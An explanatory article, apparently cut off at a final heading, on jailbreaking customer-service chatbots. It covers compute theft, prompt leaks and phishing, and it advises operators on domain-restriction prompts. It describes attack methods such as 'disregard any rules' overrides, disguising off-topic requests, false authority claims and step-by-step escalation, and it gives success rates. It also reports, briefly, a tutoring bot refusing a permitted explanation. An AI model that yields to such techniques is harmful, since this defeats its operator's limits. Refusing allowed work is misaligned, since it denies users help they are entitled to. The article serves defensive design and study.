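# Jailbreaking customer-service chatbots: stolen computing, leaked information and phishing

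## How a support bot is built and how it is misused

A support bot is a chatbot that uses a large language model to help a company's customers with its products or services. The company operating the bot seldom trains the model itself, and instead pays a provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, for each use. The operator also gives the model written instructions about which subjects and tasks to handle, and these subjects and tasks are the bot's domain. Users can often jailbreak a bot, which means they write messages that get it to leave its domain or drop some other limit.

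In an early and widely reported case in January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the parcel firm DPD's bot about a missing parcel and got neither an answer nor a way to reach a human. According to Barrhead News, he told reporters he was so frustrated that he "tried to find out what it actually could do". He asked for a joke and then for a poem about a useless parcel chatbot, and the bot produced both. It swore after he told it to "disregard any rules", according to the Australian Computer Society's magazine. It also called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. One of his posts drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC article *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD switched off the AI part of the chat and blamed an error after a system update. That may well be true, but a jailbreak could still have been involved, because an update can loosen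 a restriction that a customer then exploits.

Beauchamp was an annoyed customer amusing himself, and he embarrassed DPD. Other people have more to gain from misusing a support bot, and the main harms they cause are stolen computing, leaked information and phishing.

- **Stolen computing.** People who want a language model without paying for it send their own work through the bot, and resellers do the same in order to sell the access on. The operator gets the bill.
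- **Leaked information.** Curious users and attackers get the bot to disclose its hidden instructions, which make the next jailbreak easier to write, or details about other customers.
- **Deception of third parties.** Fraudsters use the bot to write phishing messages, or to send a malicious link through the company's own channels, where the recipients are more likely to trust it.

In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 513 open-source projects that turn free access to a chat product into a service other programs can call. Of these, 93.0% were created in 2026. One example, Chipotlai Max, converts the support bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a back end for coding software. Another, Poison Claude, advertises discounted model use funded by pooled promotional cloud credits. Most of the projects have nothing to do with customer service,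 and just over half draw on the public chat sites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. The count is therefore good evidence that many people want free model use and know how to get it, but weak evidence of how often they get it from a support bot.

### The path of one message

When a customer of an online shop asks the chatbot where an order is, the chat window, a small program in the web page, sends the question to a server. Which server depends on how the operator set up the bot. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made packages that let a site owner add a bot without much programming, and found two arrangements. Seven of the plugins work only with WordPress, the leading software for building websites. They send the message to the shop's own server, which forwards it to the provider with the operator's API key, a secret code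 that identifies the account to charge. The other ten work on any site. They send the message to the plugin vendor's server, and the vendor deals with the provider and charges the operator a periodic fee.

Whichever server receives the question then assembles the text that the model will read. The system prompt comes first and contains the operator's standing instructions on what the company sells, what tone to take and what to refuse. The conversation so far comes next, because the model keeps no memory between calls. Each message has a role, a label that identifies its source to the model. The usual roles are system (the operator), user (the customer), assistant (the bot's earlier replies) and tool (the output of a program).

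The application attaches these labels, so they are only as reliable as the application. Eight of the 17 plugins keep the conversation history in the visitor's browser and accept it back unchecked, so a visitor can forge messages in other roles.

A general model has no information about this particular shop, so most operators use retrieval, in which the server searches an index of the operator's documents for passages that match the question and adds the best matches to the model's input. To imitate a typical shop, Kaya and colleagues copied 35 product pages from a maker of water bottles and cut them into overlapping chunks of 600 tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers measure and bill model use in tokens.

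Retrieval can supply the returns policy, but to locate a particular parcel the bot needs a tool, which is a function the model can call. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the sequence. A message from the application lists the available tools and explains how to use each one. Instead of answering the customer, the model writes a request that names the tool and fills in details such as an order number. Software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation under the tool role. The model then runs again and may call more tools before it writes its reply, which goes back through the same server to the chat window.

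Tools are spreading quickly among small operators. The most popular plugin in the survey introduced them in February 2025, and by April Kaya and colleagues had found 144 bots using them. Forty-three could search the web, 40 could offer appointments through the booking service Calendly, and 42 had functions written by their operators, for example to track orders. A jailbroken bot that only produces text can embarrass its operator or waste money, but one with tools can do more harm because it can also change things outside the chat.

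Providers charge the operator for each token the model reads and, at a higher rate, for each token it writes. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). At those prices, an answer about an order that takes 4,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs half a cent. If a customer asks for a long computer program instead, a 6,000-token reply with the same amount of input costs 3.4 cents, almost seven times as much. These amounts matter to a company only when somebody automates the requests.

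### How many sites run such a bot

The best count comes from the same survey, in which Kaya and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for code that identifies each of the 17 plugins. They found 10,417 sites using the plugins in the August 2024 edition, which covers 38.3 million registered domains. By April 2025 the figure was 17,474, a rise of 68% in eight months, and most of the increase came from plugins that work on any site.

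A site can have traces of a chatbot plugin but no working bot. When the researchers visited 200 randomly chosen sites in September 2024, only 125 had a bot that answered. Another 37 displayed a bot that did not answer, and in 13 of those cases the operator had used up its OpenAI quota. If the share of working bots was the same across the whole August list, about 6,500 were live.

The survey also undercounts, perhaps by a great deal, because it leaves out the customer-service suites that larger companies buy, such as Zendesk and Intercom. Kaya and colleagues considered these more complex and generally less prone to the weaknesses they were studying. The survey covers mostly small businesses and organisations, along with some local governments, universities and airports. DPD's bot, which ran on Google's Dialogflow, was the kind of large-company system it left out. Google had cited the bot as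 a success for resolving 32% of customer queries without a human. A large company with an established supplier can therefore still lose control of what its bot talks about, and nobody has counted how many such companies are exposed. In November 2026, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a study of manipulative sales assistants, still relied on Kaya and colleagues for its figure of more than 10,000 websites.

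### A general model under two limits

The model that answers a customer's question about a parcel can also write Python, translate a contract or help with a history essay. The operator does not remove these abilities when connecting the model to a shop. Instead, the operator instructs the model to stick to the shop's business, and the model has to apply that instruction anew to every request.

Kaya and colleagues extracted the system prompts of 219 live bots, and 97% of them included an instruction to turn away questions outside the bot's scope. The researchers take this as a sign that operators are trying to prevent abuse and control costs.

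The provider also trains the model to refuse certain requests whoever makes them, such as help with building weapons. OpenAI's *Model Spec* places such rules at "root level", where neither operators nor users can override them, and otherwise gives operators broad freedom to shape the bot.

An operator's protection depends on which of these limits a request violates. Writing code is a legitimate use of a language model, and providers advertise it. A customer who asks a shop's bot for a sorting algorithm therefore breaks only the operator's rule, and the provider's safety training does not stop the request. A request for a phishing kit conflicts with both the operator's rule and the provider's training, so the model may refuse it even after a user has persuaded the bot to leave its domain. For harmless but expensive requests, the domain restriction is the only barrier inside the model. It is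 also the weaker of the two limits, since it is usually a few sentences that the operator wrote or copied from a template.

Researchers do not agree on what to call an attack on each limit. Kaya and colleagues define a jailbreak as involving two parties, a provider and a user who wants to get round the provider's safeguards. Prompt injection involves a third, the application's developer, whose instructions an outsider subverts. The injection is direct if the outsider is the user, and indirect if the outsider plants instructions in material that the bot will read, such as a product review. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) instead defines a jailbreak as a user's attempt to override system instructions about safety, and prompt injection as a tool's output overriding the user. Beauchamp's instruction to disregard the rules was direct prompt injection under the first set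 of definitions, but does not fit neatly into either category under the second.

From here on, *jailbreak* means anything a user writes to get the bot past a limit set by the operator or the provider. *Indirect prompt injection* has its usual meaning of instructions that someone other than the current user has hidden in content the bot reads.

### Ranking instructions, and why models still disobey

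The system prompt, the customer's message and the retrieved passages all reach the model as text, and nothing inherent in text separates an instruction from a remark. Providers address this by training models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything from documents or tools. Wallace and colleagues set out the idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They found that a model trained this way resisted attacks much better than one that was only given the ranking in its system prompt. In some cases, combining the two worked best.

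OpenAI's current version has more levels. OpenAI's root rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, the instructions of the developer (OpenAI's word for the operator), the user's instructions, and default guidelines that context alone can override. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the ranking is fundamentally unchanged.

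Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, state the rule for applying such a ranking: the model should obey every instruction in the conversation except those that conflict with a higher-ranked one. This is difficult because no separate software compares the instructions and removes the lower-ranked ones. The model has to notice conflicts itself, and they are not obvious when a request falls at the edge of the bot's domain. For example, if a delivery firm's bot may discuss only deliveries, it may be unclear whether it can write a customer a script that checks a tracking page every hour.

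Models also fail when instructions plainly conflict. Kariyappa and Suh, of NVIDIA, divide the task of resolving a conflict into three steps: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which one takes priority, and giving an answer that follows that decision. They read the written reasoning of three models to see which step had gone wrong. In one test, they gave Google's Gemma-4-31B a system prompt that allowed answers only in English, then added some ordinary conversation before asking for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange, but never after eight.

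A language rule is an artificial test, and the same model performed well in long conversations when the conflict was about secrets or access, so the collapse is not general. But a domain restriction resembles the language rule, since the operator states it once at the top and the customer's latest request comes at the end.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models, also found that separating system messages from user messages did not reliably establish which took priority, even in simple disagreements about formatting. Newer models may do better, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the same basic fault, in which the model internally gives the user's request more weight than the higher-priority rule. In October 2026, OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect its specification, according to CNA's *OpenAI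 says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

A model can also reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's examples, the system prompt contained a secret access code and an instruction not to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) describing the system instructions. The model's reasoning correctly stated that the access code must not appear, but the pseudocode it then wrote included it.

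## Writing the rule that confines the bot to its domain

The simplest system prompt names the company and tells the model to help its customers. How the model handles an off-domain request then depends partly on who trained it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a developer who sets up an agent for a recipe app and does not mention any other subject. If a user asks for the latest sports news, the model should decline and offer cooking help, because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions. Anthropic leans the other way in its constitution for its Claude models. If the operator's prompt neither covers nor excludes a request, Claude should generally help, using its judgment about what the operator would want. For example, Claude can typically answer a general coding question when deployed as a support bot for a software product.

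The two companies might well agree about both cases, since sports news is further from recipes than coding is from software support. But the operator in Anthropic's example pays for general programming help, which is also what people want from a hijacked support bot. An operator who objects has to say so. Anthropic lets operators stop Claude from producing anything unrelated to their core use case, and they don't have to explain why.

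### The parts of a rule

Copperwick, an online shop invented for this example, sells pans, knives and baking tins. To confine its bot to that business, the shop needs to write a role, a list of allowed tasks, a list of forbidden tasks, a fallback reply and some examples.

A sentence or two is enough to state the bot's role. *Customer support agent*, Anthropic's guide for developers, uses the example of Eva, an assistant for the fictional Acme Insurance Company that provides information about car insurance and helps customers get quotes. A role gives the model something to compare requests with, but doesn't tell it how to handle those that don't fit.

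The allowed list should contain tasks as well as subjects. *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism* (2025) describes a bot for visitors to Hsinchu in Taiwan that accepts questions about food, lodging, transport, safety and accessibility, and refuses and redirects the rest. A list of subjects is quick to write, but a request can fit a listed subject and still have nothing to do with customer service. Examples include a 2,000-word story about a frying pan, a Python program that calculates the pan's volume, and Ashley Beauchamp's poem about DPD. Copperwick should therefore list what the bot may do, such as recommending products, explaining how to care for them, tracking orders and arranging returns. Anthropic's method for making such a list is to outline an ideal conversation and break it into tasks.

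The forbidden list covers the misuse that the operator expects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to keep words like "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions, and to write decision rules where the model has to use judgment. Copperwick can forbid program code outright, but questions that touch on health need a rule about when and how to answer, because customers have good reasons to ask what a pan is made of.

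The fallback reply is what the bot says when it declines a request. According to Anthropic's constitution, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Copperwick's reply should therefore mention what the bot does and how to reach a person. It should also be short, since the operator pays for refusals too.

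Anthropic recommends including at least four or five sample exchanges, and its *Keep Claude in character with role prompting and prefilling* suggests listing common scenarios with the expected responses. Some of the samples should show the bot accepting an odd-looking but legitimate request, because a set containing only refusals may lead it to turn customers away. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models keep to an assigned purpose, treats accepting the right requests and refusing the wrong ones as a single ability, and it found that even the strongest models it tested were far from reliable.

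### Requests at the edge of the domain

Suppose a customer buying a casserole dish as a wedding present asks the bot for a short poem about it to put on the gift card. The poem costs about as much as any other reply and may please the customer. The risk is that a rule permitting creative writing about products also permits the 2,000-word story. If the bot refuses, Copperwick loses some goodwill but probably not the sale. Copperwick can get most of the benefit with a narrow exception that lets the bot write a gift message of up to four lines for an item in the order.

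Another customer asks whether a rival shop sells the same frying pan for less. The bot has no reliable source for that price, and a wrong figure would mislead the customer and might send the sale elsewhere. But a flat refusal looks evasive, and the customer may leave without learning that Copperwick matches prices. Anthropic's sample prompt bans any mention of competitors' products or services. In OpenAI's example, a store's bot may not bring up other stores itself or disparage them, and it steers the customer towards the store's own products. OpenAI's approach suits Copperwick better. The bot can give Copperwick's own price and its price-match policy. It must not claim that Copperwick is the cheapest without knowing, and Anthropic's constitution does not let operators use Claude to deceive users in ways that damage their interests.

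A café owner ordering 30 pans in three sizes asks for a spreadsheet formula that totals the order and applies a bulk discount. This is the hardest of the four requests because it is both a real purchase and a request for code. Answering might help close a large order, but it would also let anyone get code, perhaps even a long macro, by describing it as part of an order. Refusing could lose the order. However, the café owner needs only the total, which the bot can provide by calling the shop's pricing tool. Customers who want to try different quantities in a spreadsheet have to do without the formula, but Copperwick can accept that in return for a ban on code with no exceptions to argue over.

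Finally, a customer with a nickel allergy asks whether a stainless steel pan is safe to cook with. A wrong "yes" could injure someone. Refusing to discuss it would withhold what the steel contains, which the customer needs to know and Copperwick may know. The rule can have the bot report the composition on the product page and leave the medical judgment to a doctor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide cautions that missing evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". If the product page does not mention nickel, the bot should say that it does not know, not that the pan is nickel-free. If the customer describes a severe reaction in progress, Claude's constitution calls for a referral to emergency services whatever the operator has written.

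With these decisions made, Copperwick's rule might read as follows, with sample exchanges after it:

> You are the assistant for Copperwick, which sells pans, knives and baking tins. You help customers choose products, care for them, place and track orders, and return goods. Do only these tasks. Never write or explain program code, including spreadsheet formulas. If a customer wants an order total, use the pricing tool. Do not write essays, stories or homework answers, even if they mention our products. You may write a gift message of up to four lines for an item in the customer's order. If a customer asks about another shop's prices, give our price and our price-match policy. Do not comment on the other shop. If a customer asks whether a material is safe for their health, report what the product page lists and suggest asking a doctor. If the page does not answer the question, say you do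 not know. If anyone may be in danger, tell the customer to contact the emergency services. For anything else, reply: "I can only help with Copperwick products and orders. To reach our staff, please use the contact form."

The rule still depends on how the model interprets it, and users can reword an off-domain request until it resembles an allowed one. But it settles the foreseeable cases in advance, while a vague instruction like "help our customers" leaves them open. In an example from Anthropic's constitution, an operator writes "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language", and then a customer writes in French. The model has to guess whether the operator cared about the language or only about the tone.

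### What operators write in practice

Few small operators seem to do this. Kaya and colleagues tested 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular chatbot plugin, and extracted 219 live system prompts through a flaw in how the plugin handled messages. They compared these prompts with the templates that the plugin's vendor supplied and found that 76% contained more than four-fifths of a known template, and 31% were exact copies.

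Operators who changed a template mostly gave the bot a name, added the company's address or a description of the business, told the bot to ask for contact details, or adjusted its tone, sometimes to "sassy". None of these changes affects which tasks the bot accepts. About 5% of the prompts explicitly told the bot to collect personal details. These details pass to both the plugin's vendor and the model's provider, which may put the operator in breach of privacy law.

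The earlier figure of 97% for prompts that tell the bot to turn away out-of-scope questions overstates how many operators had a working domain restriction. Kaya and colleagues counted instructions such as replying "Hmm, I am not sure" when the supplied information does not contain the answer. This guards against invented answers but does not clearly apply to a user who wants the bot to write a program. Two of the four templates, matched to 36% and 27% of the prompts, ban only *questions* unrelated to the supplied information. The template matched to another 33% also bans unrelated *tasks*.

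The sample is biased because it covers a single plugin and leaves out the 81 bots that did not reveal their prompts, some of which may have had stricter ones. It is also dated. Kaya and colleagues told the vendor about the flaw in October 2024, and by December the vendor had fixed it and issued stricter templates that expressly forbid coding. The researchers think the ban was probably a response to abuse that customers had reported. Since so many operators copy the vendor's templates, that change may have done more to restrict new bots than anything the operators wrote themselves.

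### Whether the wording makes a difference

Kaya and colleagues also tested the effect of wording directly, on a simulated shop with the water-bottle pages described earlier. They wrote three system prompts, all of which began by making the bot a sales agent for the bottles. The loose prompt instructed it to respond positively and set no strict limits on unrelated tasks. The general prompt prohibited tasks unrelated to the bot's role and data. The specific prompt also listed coding, programming and explanations of code among the prohibited tasks.

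The researchers then tried to get the bot to write code. They chose coding because it has nothing to do with selling bottles and language models are good at it. In the runs that imitated an ordinary customer, the attack was a single message claiming that the bot's role had changed and asking for a short, standard Python program. An attempt succeeded if the reply contained the relevant code. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 11 commercial models, for 110 runs per prompt.

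| Models | Runs per prompt | Loose prompt | General prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro) | 30 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 110 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text reports a success rate of about 20% under the loose prompt, but its detailed results show 11 successes in 110 attempts, or 10%. Ten of the 11 came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the program every time, and the other came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The remaining nine models never complied, even under the loose prompt. For this attack, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the wording of the prompt, which made the most difference with the weakest model.

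The experiment supports including a general ban on unrelated tasks to guard against ordinary messages. It cannot show that naming coding adds anything against those messages, because the general prompt had already reduced the successes to zero. In other runs, where the researchers forged messages in more trusted roles, the prompt that named coding cut the successes by more than half compared with the general one. Naming the likely abuse is therefore worth a sentence, mainly in case another protection fails. But the researchers tested only the activity that the prompt named, so a ban on coding may do little against someone who wants essays or translations.

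It is also unclear how much the loose prompt restricted the bot. The template it adapts contains an instruction to refuse any question not about the supplied information, and Kaya and colleagues do not make clear whether they kept that instruction. If they did, the experiment compared a ban on unrelated questions with a ban on unrelated tasks, and its result would be a good reason for operators to use the word "tasks".

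Zero successes in 110 runs is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if every run were independent, a true success rate of up to about 3% could produce that result, and someone with a script can try hundreds of times. The runs were not fully independent, since each set of ten repeated the same message to the same model. The attack was also simple. The researchers picked the best of five versions after trials on some of the models, did not adapt it when a bot refused, and said they were not trying to develop new or advanced attacks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better or worse. The experiment counted only successful attacks, so it does not show whether the stricter prompts turned away genuine customers.

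### Current provider guidance

Anthropic's support guide makes staying on topic part of the bot's design. In its ideal conversation, the customer wanders off topic and the bot steers back to car insurance. The guide also sets a target that 95% of replies should relate directly to car insurance "or the customer's specific query". Read literally, that last phrase would count a Python answer to a Python question as on topic.

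The sample prompt in the guide is weaker than the advice around it. Its five guardrails limit the bot to the listed types of insurance, have it politely decline when asked about other types, and forbid speculation about future products, unauthorised promises and mentions of competitors. None forbids unrelated tasks, and none of the five sample exchanges shows a request unrelated to insurance. Claude generally helps by default when the prompt doesn't cover a request, so an operator who copies the sample should add a rule against unrelated tasks and a sample exchange with such a request.

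The operator should also move the guardrails into the system prompt. The sample code puts only the bot's identity there and sends everything else, including the guardrails, as the first user message. The guardrails then have the same priority as whatever the customer types next, which defeats the purpose of the instruction hierarchy.

OpenAI's recent guides offer less on this subject. The GPT-5.5 guide suggests dividing complex prompts into short sections for the role, personality, goal, success criteria, constraints, output and stopping rules. A domain restriction fits under the constraints. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, which covers the company's current models, has no advice on scoping a support bot. Several of its sample prompts tell the model to keep working until it has delivered everything the user asked for. These prompts suit long, unsupervised jobs and confine the model to the "task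 scope", but if an operator pastes them into a support bot without defining that scope, they encourage the model to complete unrelated requests, such as programming work.

According to the GPT-6.2 guide, OpenAI's main programming interface now places the text of its separate instructions field after the conversation instead of before it. OpenAI advises developers to put standing instructions in a developer message at the start, so that it can cache them (reuse its earlier processing of unchanged text). Copperwick could keep its full rule there and repeat one sentence of it in the instructions field, close to the customer's latest request. The repetition might counteract the fading that Kariyappa and Suh measured in long conversations, but OpenAI recommends the field for guidance that applies only to the current request and offers no evidence either way.

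## How users get a bot to answer outside its domain

On 30 October 2026, dusoft (2026) posted on Mastodon about a chat with the support bot of Bright Data, a company that sells tools for web scraping (collecting data from websites automatically). When dusoft asked for a story, the bot replied that it could help with Bright Data's services but not with "unrelated creative writing requests". dusoft then asked for a pirate story about Bright Data's scraping support, arguing that this was related to the company's services. According to the post, the bot went along with it and was now "(kind of) jail broken".

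The story can't have cost Bright Data much, but dusoft got it with only a small change to the request. Judging by the refusal, the bot sorted requests by whether they related to the company, and a story about the company does. dusoft could also see from the refusal what was wrong with the first request. Copperwick's rule covers this case because it bans stories even if they mention the shop's products, and its fallback reply lists the bot's tasks without explaining the refusal. A persistent user could still look for a task that the rule doesn't mention.

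Other users falsely claim authority, work up to the request in small steps, or build on an answer the bot should not have given. The model has little information beyond the text of the conversation, much of which the user writes.

### Making a request look like the bot's business

A user can disguise an off-domain task as one the bot is meant to handle. For example, a student can reword an algebra problem as a question about interest on an account and send it to a bank's bot. The disguise works because genuine customers normally use words like "account" and "interest", so a bot that refused every message containing them would be useless. The model has to identify the underlying task, and a short system prompt rarely explains how.

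*OffTopicEval* suggests that an off-domain request may also make the model less likely to follow the system prompt because the request comes immediately before the reply. The paper uses software to map its test questions, placing those with similar meanings close together. Rewording moved the off-domain questions towards the genuine ones, but the two groups did not fully overlap.

Disguising a question to fit a bot's domain makes the answers less accurate. The same researchers gave five models a set of exam questions, first as written and then reworded to suit a bank's bot. Llama-3.3 answered 83.5% of the originals correctly and 71.3% of the reworded versions, and the other four models lost between 12 and 14 percentage points. The free answers a user gets this way are probably still good enough for many purposes.

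### Refusal rates in OffTopicEval

*OffTopicEval*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measures how often such disguises succeed. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 bots, including a bank's assistant, a medical appointment scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each prompt set out the bot's role, its allowed and forbidden behaviour, a fallback reply, sample exchanges and rules for resisting prompt injection. These prompts are more thorough than most that Kaya and colleagues found on live sites, so vague instructions are unlikely to explain the failures.

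ChatGPT wrote 50 genuine questions for each bot, and three people checked that they fell within its domain. The researchers took 3,351 off-domain questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to law. They asked these plainly, then had a Llama model reword each one for each bot to resemble a question about that bot's business. A second model compared the versions and classified 98.55% of the reworded questions as equivalent to the originals.

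The researchers ran the test on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six closed models that providers sell access to. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its acceptance rate *A*, the share of genuine questions it answers, and its average refusal rate *R*:

> score = 2 × *A* × *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

*R* is the average of two refusal rates, one for the plain off-domain questions and one for the reworded ones. GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of the genuine questions. It refused 98.38% of the plain off-domain questions and 63.35% of the reworded ones, so its *R* is 80.87. Its score is 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 ÷ (99.05 + 80.87), or 89.04. Because the score is a harmonic mean, a model can't make up for a low rate with a high one. A bot that refuses everything has an *R* of 100 and an *A* of 0, so it scores 0, while an ordinary average would give it 50.

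The closed models, tested in English, did as follows (all figures except the score are percentages):

| Model | Score | Genuine questions accepted | Plain off-domain questions refused | Reworded questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
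| GPT-4o mini | 77.07 | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |

The bottom three are the providers' smaller, cheaper models, which an operator might pick for a simple support bot. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered almost two-thirds of the reworded questions, though it seems safe when users ask plainly. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain questions, which its system prompt forbade, but refused most of the reworded ones. The researchers do not explain this reversal. The disguised questions may have triggered the prompt's rules about manipulation, while ordinary exam questions seemed too harmless to refuse.

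The score can also hide what matters most to a particular operator. Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini are fewer than three points apart, but GPT-4o mini turned away 35% of genuine questions. For a shop, that would be far worse than answering the occasional biology question. An operator should weigh the three rates separately, according to how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Most open-weight models did worse on the reworded questions. Qwen-3 235B, the largest in the test, accepted 99% of genuine questions and refused 99% of plain off-domain ones, but refused only 29% of the reworded ones. Llama-3.3 70B refused 4% of the reworded questions. Mistral 24B refused 76% of them, but it also refused 27% of genuine questions. The paper's text is less reliable than its tables. One passage reports that models miss about 12% of plain off-domain questions, and another that they refuse only about 64%.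 The abstract names Mistral 24B as the best open-weight model, with a score of 79.96, but the tables give 88.64 for Qwen-3 30B when it reasons before replying.

That result also complicates the paper's conclusion that reasoning makes models easier to fool. Across seven sizes of Qwen-3, the versions with reasoning refused an average of 50% of plain off-domain questions, compared with 70% for the versions without it. But on reworded questions, reasoning cut the 32B model's refusal rate from 17% to 4% and raised the 30B model's from 24% to 93%. An operator therefore can't assume that turning reasoning on will help or hurt.

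As the researchers added successive parts of the system prompt, Llama-3.3's refusal rate for plain questions rose from 18% to 71%, but its refusal rate for reworded questions never exceeded 5%.

The researchers also translated the reworded questions into Chinese and Hindi. All 12 open-weight models in the main comparison refused at least slightly more of the reworded questions in Hindi than in English, and Qwen-3 235B's refusal rate rose from 29% to 62%. The models sometimes also refused more genuine customer questions in Hindi. Mistral 24B accepted 73% of genuine questions in English but only 49% in Hindi.

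Operators can learn only so much from the test. A bot that refuses a small request, such as an exam question with four possible answers, may still write a program or an essay. Some of the plain questions are also close to a bot's business, since the MMLU subjects include accounting and clinical medicine. The rewording was fairly simple, because one model did it from a fixed set of instructions. The researchers report that they got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question by transforming a plain off-domain prompt further, but they did not publish the method. They consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy bot.

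The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Tests of 2026 models have mostly covered related questions, such as how a model handles a questionable request after refusing another. A cheap current model may well do better than Flash-Lite did, but the operator would have to test it to find out.

### Claiming authority or a new role

A user can make an off-topic request openly by claiming to be someone entitled to make it, such as a manager or a developer, or by saying that the bot's job has changed, as Kaya and colleagues did in their water-bottle shop. That claim rarely worked when sent as an ordinary message.

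Unless the software around it identifies the user, a support bot has only the user's claim about who they are, and models give such claims too much weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who wrote a passage mainly from how it sounds, not from its role label.

Geng and colleagues compared how strongly social rank and message roles affect which instructions a model follows. They gave models two incompatible instructions, such as to write at least 300 words and to write fewer than 50, and looked at the replies that followed exactly one of them. When one instruction was in the system message and the other in the user's, GPT-4o mini followed the system message in 47.5% of those replies. When both were in the user's message, one attributed to a chief executive and the other to an intern, it followed the chief executive in 70.0%.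 It followed an instruction backed by most experts in 77.8%. The corresponding rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 23.6%, 32.4% and 62.0%.

The researchers suggest that models learn about rank and consensus from the human writing they train on, where both appear constantly, and encounter system and user roles only later in training. The experiment doesn't show that a user who claims to be a chief executive could override an operator's system prompt, because the social tests put both instructions in the same message. The three models also date from 2024. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) introduced a training dataset meant to make models rank instructions more reliably, so newer models may be less influenced by a user's claimed rank.

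Claimed authority still had some effect on more recent models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, held 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. They asked for help making regulated drugs and tried seven persuasion techniques known to work on people. Attributing the request to an authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%. The researchers think models learn deference from human text, and that training with human feedback adds to it by rewarding replies people find polite and cooperative.

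That study tests the provider's limits, not an operator's, so its results don't show whether the effect on a domain restriction would be larger or smaller, or by how much.

### Moving in small steps

A conversation can leave the domain without anyone planning it. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their students, uses the term "off-task drift" for a bot that follows a student away from its purpose and does not steer back. It separates this from a "guardrail breach", in which the bot does something the system prompt explicitly forbids. Drift can be harder to spot in a log because the bot may not break any single instruction. The study also recorded bots refusing requests that their prompts allowed. One bot was allowed to explain concepts but refused to explain what a p-value is because it "cannot give answers".

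A user can cause this drift deliberately. For example, a Copperwick customer might ask which pot suits a beef stew, then how long to cook the stew, then for a week of dinners, and finally for an essay on French peasant cooking. Few bots would write the essay if asked for it first, but after the dinner plan it is only a small extension of what the bot has already done.

The model rereads the conversation before each reply and treats its own earlier answers as evidence of what kind of conversation it is, so it is more likely to continue the pattern than to break it. The system prompt also has less influence in longer conversations, as Kariyappa and Suh found when Gemma stopped keeping to English.

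In the study by Meincke and colleagues, asking in small steps worked much better than claiming authority. Models complied with an objectionable request 83% of the time after granting a milder request of the same kind, compared with 47% when asked directly. Jordan (2026) reports in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that earlier studies of gradual escalation reached average success rates of 84% to 94% on harmful requests.

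A friendly preamble alone seems to achieve much less. *OffTopicEval* put a series of ordinary banking questions to a bank assistant before an off-domain one. With plain off-domain questions, the preamble changed 3–6% of the outcomes for Gemma-3 and Mistral and none for Qwen-3. Reworded questions got through more often as the preamble grew longer, most of all with Gemma-3. Jordan found the reverse in a different setting, where nine models from 2025 and 2026 were asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution. All nine were less willing to give one, by between 4 and 35 percentage points, after answering a neutral factual question on the same subject. A neutral opening may establish a cautious tone. The escalation studies suggest that the earlier requests have to lead towards the final one.

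### After the first lapse

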